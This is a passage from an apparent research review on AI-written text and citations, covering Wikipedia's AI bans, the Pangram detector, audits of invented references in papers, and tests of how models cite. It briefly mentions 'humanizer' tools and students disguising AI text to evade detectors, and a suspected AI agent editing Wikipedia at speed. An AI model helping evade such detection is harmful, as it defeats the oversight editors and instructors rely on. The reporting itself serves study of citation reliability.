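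Wiki Education has published several figures on AI use before and after the change. They are easy to confuse because they count different things.

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| New articles that Pangram flagged | 2022 to mid-2025 | 178 of 3,078 (6%) |
| Alerts that concerned live articles | second half of 2025 | 314 of 1,406 (22%) |
| New editors with more than one alert | autumn 2025 | 217 of 6,357 (3%) |
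| Participants with an alert on a live article | autumn 2025 | 5% |
| Participants whom staff expected to add AI text to live articles | autumn 2025 | about 25% |
| Student-added content that Pangram flagged | by mid-2026 | just above 10% |

Wiki Education projected the 25% by extending the trend of earlier terms, then compared it with the 5% it observed. The trend might have levelled off without the training, and there was no untrained group of students for comparison. The 10% doesn't mean that the 5% doubled, because it measures content instead of people and seems to include drafts, where most of the flags occur.

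The by-term figures from the Princeton and Mississippi team are better evidence because the team used the same measure throughout. The share of flagged content was near zero until ChatGPT's release, peaked in spring 2025 and has fallen since the intervention began. Some of that fall is probably due to students who stopped pasting AI text, but some may be due to students who learned about the detector from the emails and disguised the text. Wiki Education acknowledges having no good way to estimate how much AI text Pangram misses, and is concerned about "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors.

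None of these figures measures whether citations improved. To find out, staff would have to repeat the 2025 reading on a sample of 2026 articles, including unflagged ones. Wiki Education has instead assigned some of the checking to students. In one new exercise, students take text that Pangram flagged in a past participant's article and look for its claims in the cited source. In another, they do the same for a classmate's draft.

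Because of the programme, staff also postponed other improvements to the training materials and set aside work to connect their course software to the systems universities use. Of the instructors who received alerts, 87% rated them somewhat or very useful.

### How far to trust the detector

All of this depends on Pangram, whose maker donated the service to Wiki Education, but there is good evidence that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The Princeton and Mississippi team used it to check student edits made from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release, without giving it the dates, and it classed all of them as human. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of student essays, cites an evaluation by Jabarian and Imas in which Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI or AI writing for human.

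The detector's mistakes in the student programme mostly involved bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. Wiki Education turned off the alerts for those exercises and now scans only prose. A few other flags were correct but unfair to the students, who had copied passages that were already AI-written from existing Wikipedia articles to work on them.

Texts that a person wrote and a model then polished are harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged about 80% of texts that AI had only refined, while GPTZero, a competing detector, flagged just under half. Wiki Education found that the smallest corrections by Grammarly, a writing assistant, never triggered a flag from Pangram, but its more advanced writing features did. A flag is therefore good evidence that a model shaped the wording, but it doesn't show who supplied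 the content, and Wikipedia's rules depend on that distinction.

### From quick deletion to a general ban

Editors normally discuss an article for seven days before deleting it. In August 2025 English Wikipedia made an exception for AI-written pages that nobody had reviewed. If a page shows obvious signs of machine writing, an administrator can now delete it at once, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains. Administrators could already do this with vandalism and plain advertising.

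Editors supported the exception mainly because checking articles takes so much work. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes one editor who pointed out that people who can produce bogus articles quickly are a problem unless others can delete the articles just as quickly. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes another who complained that the false references take "an incredible amount of experienced editor time to clean up". Quick deletion helps most with crude cases, since a tidy article with real but irrelevant sources may show no obvious sign of AI writing.

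On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a guideline that language models should not be used "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (Willison, 2025). Many editors regarded it as a placeholder. It didn't cover using a chatbot to add five paragraphs to an existing article.

In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent editing as TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and changed others. Ellia Lebleu, who co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup and proposed the next guideline, saw danger in the pace of such agents, warning that one "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). When an agent writes an article, editors also don't have the person they would normally ask about a doubtful claim.

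Editors accepted the wider ban on 20 March. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite content in new or existing articles. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, while an editor commenting on Bayer's column put it at 45 to 2.

Earlier proposals had failed even though most contributors wanted some change. An administrator explained in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) that contributors disagreed about how to carry it out, and found some drafts too vague and others too rigid. The successful version, only a few paragraphs long, forbids one thing, allows two exceptions and leaves the details of translation to another page. Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, praised it for being simple and clear, but David Lovett,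 who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, thought it wasn't strict enough.

By then the workload had also grown. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". The vote therefore doesn't prove that Wikipedia's editors reject AI as such. Under Bayer's column, one editor took the result as proof that the community was not divided, and another replied that supporting the guideline is different from answering "no" when asked whether AI is good.

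### The exceptions, and the trouble with style

The first exception lets editors ask a model for copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. According to the guideline, a model can go further than the editor asked and change the meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports the sentence. An editor who accepts a reworded sentence therefore has to check it against the source again, even if the original sentence was correct.

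The second exception is translation from other language editions. Editors must know the source language well enough to confirm the translation, remove anything the model made up and check the original article's sources.

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* shows why these conditions matter. Wikipedia editors investigated OKA, an organisation that pays contractors, many of them in poorer countries, to translate articles. They found that OKA told the contractors to copy articles into popular chatbots. When polishing an article's opening section, contractors were supposed to accept only changes that improved readability and kept the meaning, and to verify any information from Gemini, Google's chatbot. These instructions seem sensible, but errors still got into articles. Telling contractors to check takes an organisation little effort, but checking is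 slow, and contractors may not be paid extra for it.

A translated article also keeps the original's citations. The original author may have read a cited French book, but the translator may have read only the French article. If the model alters a sentence, the footnote still cites the book, and few readers of the English version can check the sentence against it.

Some people naturally write like a language model, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone sanctions an editor. It recommends checking whether the text follows the core content policies and reviewing the editor's other recent edits. According to 林, even a very high detector score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion.

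Checking sources instead of style protects honest editors from false accusations and leads to a better investigation. Two editors who argue about whether a paragraph sounds like ChatGPT can't prove it either way, but they can open the source, and if the claim isn't there, the paragraph has to change whoever wrote it. Wiki Education's conversations with instructors who doubted the detector also went better once they were about verifiability, and many instructors who tried to verify their students' text found that they couldn't.

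### Developments since the ban

Other language editions have made similar choices. German Wikipedia had already adopted a broad ban in February 2026 by a majority of almost two thirds, a much closer vote than the English one. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian edition followed in May with the same two exceptions and also lets editors use models to find sources. Rules still differ between editions, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of an AI tool on Korean Wikipedia. It also cites research in which models made difficult editing tasks easier, but editors still had to evaluate and verify the output.

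There is no sign that the English edition will soon relax its ban. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that AI would not get a direct role in editing articles. He added that hallucinations had become less common with newer models but were still "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). By October, volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup were checking edit histories and citations as well as looking for stock phrases. One of them had built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, much as Haiku does for the Longterm Wiki. Lebleu said that the tool still makes mistakes.

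A different problem came to light in November. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a bulletin for research librarians, reports that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 news sites that the French outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Many of these references might pass a source check because the cited article does contain the claim. The check would then confirm only that Wikipedia had accurately repeated what a model wrote. Editors also have to judge whether the source is reliable enough to cite, which requires knowing something about the source itself.

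### What a small research field could borrow

Wikipedia can rely heavily on source checks because it bans original research. Editors may not add findings or arguments that nobody has published elsewhere, so in principle every claim has a source. If editors delete a bad article, someone can still use the sources to write a better one. Alignment researchers, however, write notes partly to record ideas that no one has published. Checking sources doesn't show whether a new argument is sound, and a strict verifiability rule would have excluded most of what was worth keeping in Gooen's drafts from 2017.

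But research notes also describe other people's work, and the Wikipedia test applies unchanged to those descriptions. It fits reference sites best, because most of a page on a lab's safety policy or a funder's grants is secondhand, like an encyclopedia article. An author could mark the remaining claims as original, so readers would at least know that an uncited figure of 30% on the Longterm Wiki is Claude's guess.

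Wiki Education's rule for returning text is probably the most useful thing to copy. Requiring writers to supply the passage behind each citation would shift most of the work of checking to them. This would take a minute or two if they had read the paper, and would make them read it if they hadn't. The rule would be easier to follow in alignment than on Wikipedia because so many of the field's papers are free online.

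A model could collect the passages for an AI-written wiki, and a simple text search would expose any it made up. A person would still have to judge whether each passage supports the claim, but wouldn't have to search a 40-page paper to find it. This might have caught the Longterm Wiki's error about legal AI tools, because a reader could have seen from the sentence around the figures which products they described.

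Detectors are less promising. Wiki Education could use Pangram to narrow its search because most students wrote their own text. On a wiki where Claude writes every page, a detector would flag every page, so it wouldn't narrow the search. It would do little better on a forum where many careful authors have a model polish their drafts. A small field could instead start by checking the claims that affect decisions about money or research, then check a random sample of the other claims to estimate how reliable the rest are.

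Public edit histories would help too. Wikipedia's volunteers use them to find who added a doubtful sentence, and then check that person's other edits for the same fault. This works less well when a model regenerates whole pages, since one update can change every sentence and the history may not show which ones a person approved. The maintainers of such a wiki would need to record who checked each citation and when, and cancel that record if the sentence changes.

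Having more people does not ensure that errors are caught quickly. Wikipedia has far more editors than alignment has researchers, and the tungsten claim still lasted thirteen years. Alignment researchers are often active on the same forums as their papers' readers, and they can spot a false description of their own work in seconds, as one did with the invented titles in Arb Research's review. A wiki could send each researcher the sentences that cite their work. Researchers may let flattering mistakes pass, but they will rarely overlook a claim they never made.

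Wikipedia has also tried an AI writing tool that worked fairly well. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model suggested the brief descriptions that appear with article titles. In the pilot, 375 editors saw suggestions for 3,968 articles, and 256 of those editors published 2,125 machine-written descriptions. Raters gave 90% of the accepted descriptions at least 3 out of 5, and experienced editors chose better ones than newcomers did. The suggestions were unusually easy to check, because a description is a few words long and the editor has the article at hand. An alignment wiki could start with similarly small pieces, such as one-line summaries that each paper's authors approve.

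A ban like Wikipedia's would make less sense for alignment. Wikipedia has volunteers to write its articles without AI, whereas many pages of the Longterm Wiki would not exist if a person had to write them. Wikipedia's narrower rule of August 2025, which targets text that nobody has reviewed, is a better model. Alignment editors could also do what Wiki Education did with its students' articles, and move each page that fails back to draft or cut it down to the part someone has verified, instead of deleting it.

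## Audits of reference lists in published papers

Invented citations are the easiest kind of bad citation to count, though they appeared in only 7% of the AI-written Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education checked. Several teams have now looked for them in published papers by searching catalogues for the papers' references, and two of the teams each checked about a hundred million references. The teams found that invented citations are a small fraction of all references, that they multiplied after 2023, and that moderators and peer reviewers miss most of them.

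### From 111 million references to an estimate

In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues released one of the largest audits, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers, mainly in social science and law) and PubMed Central (journal articles in medicine and the life sciences). One of the researchers, Paul Ginsparg, founded arXiv.

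The team discarded references that gave no title, which were 18.2% of the total, according to the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. It then searched for each remaining title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched. It also re-read titles that the software had garbled, and a second search brought the figure down to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference as real if the paper appeared there or if at least three records cited the same title.

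Many of the remaining unmatched references were genuine, because catalogues miss obscure journals and software misreads titles. People also cited works that don't exist before they had chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay found one such reference in papers dated 2019 and 2021.

Zhao and colleagues took the rate of unmatched references in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as the normal level of error, and counted only the rise above it as invented citations. They also held constant the mix of journals and conferences that papers cited, so that a shift towards poorly catalogued ones wouldn't be counted as invented citations.

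| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after researchers had started using chatbots to polish their prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because AI search and research assistants, which supply citations as well as text, arrived later.

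Their best-known figure, 146,932 invented citations in 2025, is partly a projection. The data stop in August, so the team fitted a growth curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December. This method doesn't justify six-digit precision, but the size is plausible, since repeating August's total for twelve months would give about 153,000.

### Why the estimate can't convict a paper

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.30% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.69% do now. The rise is 0.39 percentage points, so about 57% of today's unmatched references are invented (0.39 ÷ 0.69). The other 43% are real works that the search failed to find. The method estimates the size of each group but can't identify which references are invented, so an editor who treated every unmatched reference as fake would often be wrong.

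The estimate also assumes that the normal level of error stayed constant after 2022. To test this, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and Zhao and colleagues report that the proportion the students judged invented broadly agreed with the calculation. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the check would have revealed a large mistake but not a modest one. Other choices lower the estimate. For example, an invented title counts as real if three other papers have already copied it.

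*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly an automated lookup can overcount fabricated references when its errors go uncorrected. The first version reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. İlter then checked the papers' source files and found that the software had caused nearly all of these failures, partly by misreading identifiers. None of the 939 citations that the first version had classed as phantoms was fabricated. The new check found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), nine of them in papers from which the original software had extracted no citations.

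### How many papers are affected

The arXiv papers in the Zhao audit have about 30 references each. If every reference had a 0.39% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that a paper contains at least one would be

1 − 0.9961³⁰ = 11%

At the other extreme, if all the invented references were in papers whose whole lists were fake, only 0.39% of papers would be affected.

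The reported distribution lies between these. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10%, or one to three in a list of 30) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. If errors were independent, almost all of the 11% would fall in the first group, so the actual rise there is about a third of what independence predicts.

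Timing may explain part of the gap, because the 3.6 points are a change over the whole study period and the 0.39% is for its last month. But the more likely main reason is that the errors aren't independent. Someone who pastes in one reference without looking it up has probably pasted in others, so the same number of invented references ends up in fewer papers.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the distribution refutes the idea of "a few bad apples". It does rule out a handful of wholly fake papers as the cause, since most affected papers look normal and have mostly real references. But the clustering matters just as much to a reader, because finding one invented reference in a paper is a good reason to check the rest of the list.

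### Who makes the errors, and who gets the credit

Invented citations are more common in papers by newcomers and small teams. On arXiv, last-named authors whose papers contained invented citations had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. It had largely closed by 2025, because the authors with invented citations had increased their output much faster than the others. On SSRN, their output roughly tripled relative to the comparison group's.

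The rates are also higher in computer science and social science, and in the arXiv subfields where more of the writing looks AI-generated. The correlation across subfields is 0.44. It relies on AI-writing scores from a vendor, Pangram, but Zhao and colleagues got 0.36 when they repeated the analysis with an openly published method. These patterns make language models the most likely cause of the overall rise, though they can't show where any particular citation came from.

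Invented citations tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. Names in invented citations are 22% less likely than names in real ones to belong to an identifiable researcher. When they do, that researcher has on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references, and is somewhat more likely to have a man's name. Such names presumably appear more often in models' training text.

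The real references in the same papers lean towards prominent authors too. Zhao and colleagues think this may be the larger effect, since models recommend many more real papers than fake ones. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because newcomers who don't know the rest of a literature may cite famous people anyway. Alignment is a small field where a few names appear in most reference lists, so an invented paper credited to one of them would look especially believable.

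Researchers who get false credit are well placed to notice it. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

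### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission belongs on the site. They usually start from the title and abstract, and although software may flag an odd bibliography, nobody systematically checks the references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were invented, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented citations sent to arXiv ended up on the site.

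These figures are consistent because arXiv accepts most submissions. If they cover the same period, the rejected submissions contained only about 6% of all references but 21% of the invented ones. Moderators were good at spotting weak papers, which had more invented references, but arXiv accepted so many papers that the accepted ones still contained most of the invented references.

The team checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They estimated that 85.3% of the invented citations remained after authors, reviewers and copy editors had worked on the papers. The estimate excludes preprints that journals rejected, which may have been worse. Invented citations were clearly less common in the most cited tenth of journals and clearly more common in the least cited tenth, but there was no consistent trend in between.

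A survey in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why so many faulty references get through. Among the 94 researchers who gave usable answers, 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Each group can easily assume that the other has checked the references.

### Audits of computer science conferences

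Smaller teams have checked papers from conferences in and around AI, where people can inspect each suspicious reference instead of relying on a statistical correction. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers every paper from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Of the 17,842 papers, 295 contained at least one invented citation, and only 20 of those were from 2024. More than half of the 295 were from EMNLP 2025, the last conference in that period, where 3.7% of papers were affected.

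One audit's software flagged 2,950 papers, but nine out of ten of these were false alarms. Manual searches confirmed an invented citation in only 5% of papers with one flagged reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, likewise confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as invented references, in 14 papers. The field's main conference had 3 invented references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

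Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that the software couldn't match, and confirmed that 739 were invalid. The share of papers with invalid references averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025, so by this count much of the problem predates 2025.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found no apparently fabricated citations in the 2021 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but none of these papers acknowledged using it for citations. One citation's web address still carried the tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, though the citing paper's authors had declared using AI only for grammar. Another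 cited work was on a site where anyone can post papers, but somebody had uploaded it, with empty figures, on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented citations, published the best-known cases. It scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by the machine learning conference NeurIPS and listed 100 invented citations that its staff had confirmed. GPTZero counted 51 affected papers, while *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an academic analysis of the same cases, counts 53. Both figures are about 1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero benefits when the problem looks serious, but it also reported finding hundreds of invented citations, so the published list may be incomplete.

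An independent team got a much higher figure for the same conference. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two likely invented references. They count a real paper with a substantially wrong author list as a failure. The qualifier "likely" is important, given what happened to İlter's first count.

| Audit | Papers, 2025 | What counts | Papers affected |
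|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three computational linguistics conferences | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security venues | No work with a closely similar title | 1.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four high-performance computing conferences | Title absent from the place cited | 3.7% |
| GPTZero (vendor) | NeurIPS | Cases confirmed by the vendor's staff | about 1% |
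| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS | At least two works missing or with the wrong authors | about 5% |

Audits of medical papers can reach very different results depending on what they count as a fake reference. Researchers at Columbia University found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the rate for 2025 as one paper in 458, or 0.2%. In the Zhao audit, the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points. The Columbia team checked only references with a standard identifier, so it would have missed invented references without one.

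The change in the audit's rate is more useful than the rate itself, because the method stayed the same. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Bienz and colleagues nevertheless expect wholly invented citations to disappear as models improve. They couldn't get ChatGPT 5 to produce one, although it still got authors and identifiers wrong. The rise could be consistent with their prediction, since a paper published in early 2026 may contain references that an older model supplied a year before.

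### What a lookup can't find

All these audits check whether a cited work exists, and some check only whether its title does. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example of a reference that a title search would pass because the title is real, and the venue is also right, but every author is wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they misclassify some references of this kind. They cite a study by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr, *Trends in LLM-generated citations on arXiv*, as evidence that references with real titles but wrong details are few compared with the numbers they report. Bienz and colleagues found 46 wrong author lists in 15 papers, which suggests that corrupted references should be counted separately.

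Unsupported citations are a much bigger omission, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as more prevalent and harder to detect. At the rates Baethge and Jergas found in medicine, a paper with 30 references would have about 47 citations in its text, nearly four of them seriously wrong. At the rate found on arXiv, it would have 0.12 invented references. The two figures come from different fields, but they differ about thirtyfold, so seriously wrong citations would probably still outnumber invented references even if the rates varied a lot between fields.

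A literature could get rid of every invented citation and hardly become more reliable. An invented citation matters mostly because it shows that the author cited at least one source without opening it, and so couldn't know whether it supported the sentence.

### How far computer science can stand in for alignment

The Zhao audit includes alignment preprints on arXiv but doesn't separate them from other papers. Many alignment papers also appear at NeurIPS and other machine learning conferences, so the computer science figures are a reasonable estimate for the field. Probably between 1% and 5% of alignment papers from 2025 contain an invented or badly corrupted citation. The field has several traits associated with higher rates, including many newcomers, small teams and authors who use language models daily. But a reviewer in a small field is more likely to know that a cited paper doesn't exist.

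Even for preprints, the lookup skips much of what alignment researchers cite. The Zhao audit's instructions name blogs, industry reports and white papers as non-academic works to remove, so references to LessWrong posts or Anthropic's research blog would have been removed before anyone checked them.

Published papers are a poor stand-in for forum posts and wikis, which these audits didn't sample. A forum post usually links to its sources instead of listing them, and a reader who clicks on an invented link finds out immediately. That should make wholly invented sources rarer than in papers, where looking one up takes more effort. But links don't prevent false titles, as Arb Research's review showed, or stop a writer from citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Forum posts also have no copy editor, though this seems to matter little if journals remove only one invented citation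 in seven.

An AI-written wiki is different because its software may search for real documents before it writes. Tay compares academic search tools that work this way with ordinary chatbots and concludes that the search tools almost never invent a reference but can still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. The Longterm Wiki's 234 unsupported citations are therefore a bigger concern than any invented references a catalogue search would find.

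### Bans, caps and cheaper checks

In May 2026 arXiv began to punish authors who plainly hadn't checked a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that if the authors didn't check, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot both count as evidence. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which the author's papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will take them. One offence is enough, according to The Next Web, but a section chair has to confirm the decision and authors can appeal. arXiv representative Steinn Sigurðsson told the CERN Courier that it typically holds all co-authors responsible.

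*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it. The volume of invented citations supports their doubt. If the 3,353 that reached arXiv in August 2025 were spread three to a paper, chairs would have to rule on more than 1,100 papers from that month alone. In practice the ban will fall on the few authors who happen to get caught, though fear of it may lead others to check their citations.

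Automatic penalties for invented references could also penalize the wrong people. Sakai and colleagues warn against them because an author may have copied the reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager. That author was careless but may never have used a language model. Requiring a chair to confirm each case is sensible, and it is necessary because the software so often raises false alarms.

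The number of papers led arXiv to go further in October, and it now limits each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit. Submissions had doubled in two years, and moderators were struggling to keep up, according to Gault (2026). The scientist Prachee Avasthi objected in a post that the pace of science would now depend on how much time volunteers have. Avasthi (2026) also disclosed that Claude had organised the post from a list of grievances, and that the draft was then revised wherever the two disagreed. The cap doesn't limit how many people can submit, and it hasn't reduced the total so far. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September and, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), about 42,000 in October.

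Conferences have responded less uniformly. Fortune (2026) reports that NeurIPS answered GPTZero's list by saying that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That would make some of the cases clerical errors. Computer scientists then argued over whether to retract such papers, let the authors correct them, or reject them unread in future. Jessica (2026) describes this debate with some sarcasm in *Machine learning research is not serious research*. USENIX Security chose to reject such papers, turning away 21 of 1,181 submissions in the first round for 2026. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, hired GPTZero to check its submissions, according to the company's chief executive.

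Checking references before publication is so cheap that penalties may matter less than they seem to. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper and have publicly released their software. Authors could run it before they submit, when a false alarm would mean a minute with a search engine instead of a year's ban. A basic page on the Longterm Wiki costs at least $3, so the same check would add little more than 1%.

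## Controlled tests of how models cite and how well citations can be checked

An audit can find a bad citation in a finished paper, but it usually can't show what caused the error. In a controlled test, researchers choose the model, the prompt and whether the model can search the web, so they can change one and see what difference it makes. The results apply only to the models tested, and most of those tested in 2026 were no longer the newest by the end of that year.

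### Citing from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web search, and Naser told them to list at least eight papers and include only ones they were confident existed. Naser ran each request three times and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three catalogues.

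The share of citations without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a looser matching standard, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%, and the overall rate fell from 42% to 17%. The looser figures are probably nearer the true rate of invention. Another model searched the web for 75 of the borderline citations and found that 71 were real. Most citations counted as hallucinated under the strict standard are therefore real works, often with slightly wrong details.

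Another problem is that the rates for individual models probably include a much easier task, in which models picked five papers from a supplied list. When models cited from memory, 55% of their citations failed the strict standard on requests for classic papers and 74% on requests for recent ones, and no mix of those two rates can produce an overall rate of 42%. If the easier task is included, the rates understate how often models invent references from memory and make any model that seldom cites from memory look better than it is. GPT-5-mini gave less than half as many citations as most of the others, so some of its advantage may come from withholding doubtful citations.

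The comparison between classic and recent papers avoids this problem. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 19 percentage points overall. This is a concern for alignment, where much of the literature is only a few years old. But AI had the lowest failure rate of the four fields (27%, compared with 50% for structural engineering), presumably because so much AI research is free online and ends up in training data.

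Newer models were not always better. The failure rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5, the model that later checked footnotes for the Longterm Wiki. Checking a footnote is a different task, because the model is given the source. Naser left out the largest models, so the test is weak evidence of what the best systems at the time could do from memory.

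In a further condition, the models explained the same topics but were told not to cite anything, according to the prompts in the appendix. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that asking for citations causes models to invent them, but the result shows only that models follow an instruction not to cite. This condition didn't test what they do when the prompt doesn't mention citations.

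### Writing a reference with web search

Most researchers now use models that can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for a full bibliography entry for each. Because all the papers were real, the test measures errors in references to existing papers and can't show how often a model would invent one.

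The models filled in 84% of individual fields, such as the year or the journal, correctly. Another 10% were missing and 3.5% were partly right. Only 1.8% were fabricated, meaning that the value had no identifiable source, and 1% came from a different work. But an entry has up to nine fields, and only 51% of entries were correct in every field.

Most of these errors are minor. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had only one or two bad fields, and 14 had at least three fields taken from other works. A reader can still find a paper whose page numbers are wrong. The headline figures overstate accuracy on authors, because the test accepted any author list with the right first surname. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, notes that stricter checks give different results. When all the surnames had to match, accuracy on authors fell from 91% to 80%.

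Even with search, the models were still less accurate on recent papers. They got 93% of fields right for highly cited papers but 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched for nearly all of the recent ones. Gemini got 83% of the fields right for recent papers, while the other two models got 55% to 57%.

To correct these errors, Rao and Callison-Burch used a small program to fetch each paper's record from publishers' databases, then had the model revise its entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%, and fewer than 1% of the correct fields became wrong. Doing the search and the lookup in a single step worked less well and introduced errors into about 5% of the correct fields.

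The gain in practice is likely to be smaller, because the benchmark gave the program the web address or identifier of the right paper, which a researcher might have to find first. The same program had also supplied many of the records in the answer key. Still, copying a publisher's record is clearly safer than having a model write one.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

A citation can have correct bibliographic details and still not support the sentence it is attached to. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. In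 the first, from 2025, 78% of the citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude supported their claims. In the second, from 2026, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. The tasks and the grading differed, so these figures don't show that agents got worse.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared 14 models on the same kind of work. For each citation, they tested whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. A language model judged the last two. These are five of their results, published in May 2026:

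| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Claim is supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |

Readers who click a few links to see whether a report is trustworthy will therefore nearly always be reassured, and often wrongly.

When models searched more, the pages they cited supported fewer of their claims. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make at most two tool calls (such as searches), the cited pages supported about 80% of each model's claims. With up to 150 calls, support fell to 58% for Claude and 17% for GPT-5.4. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources.

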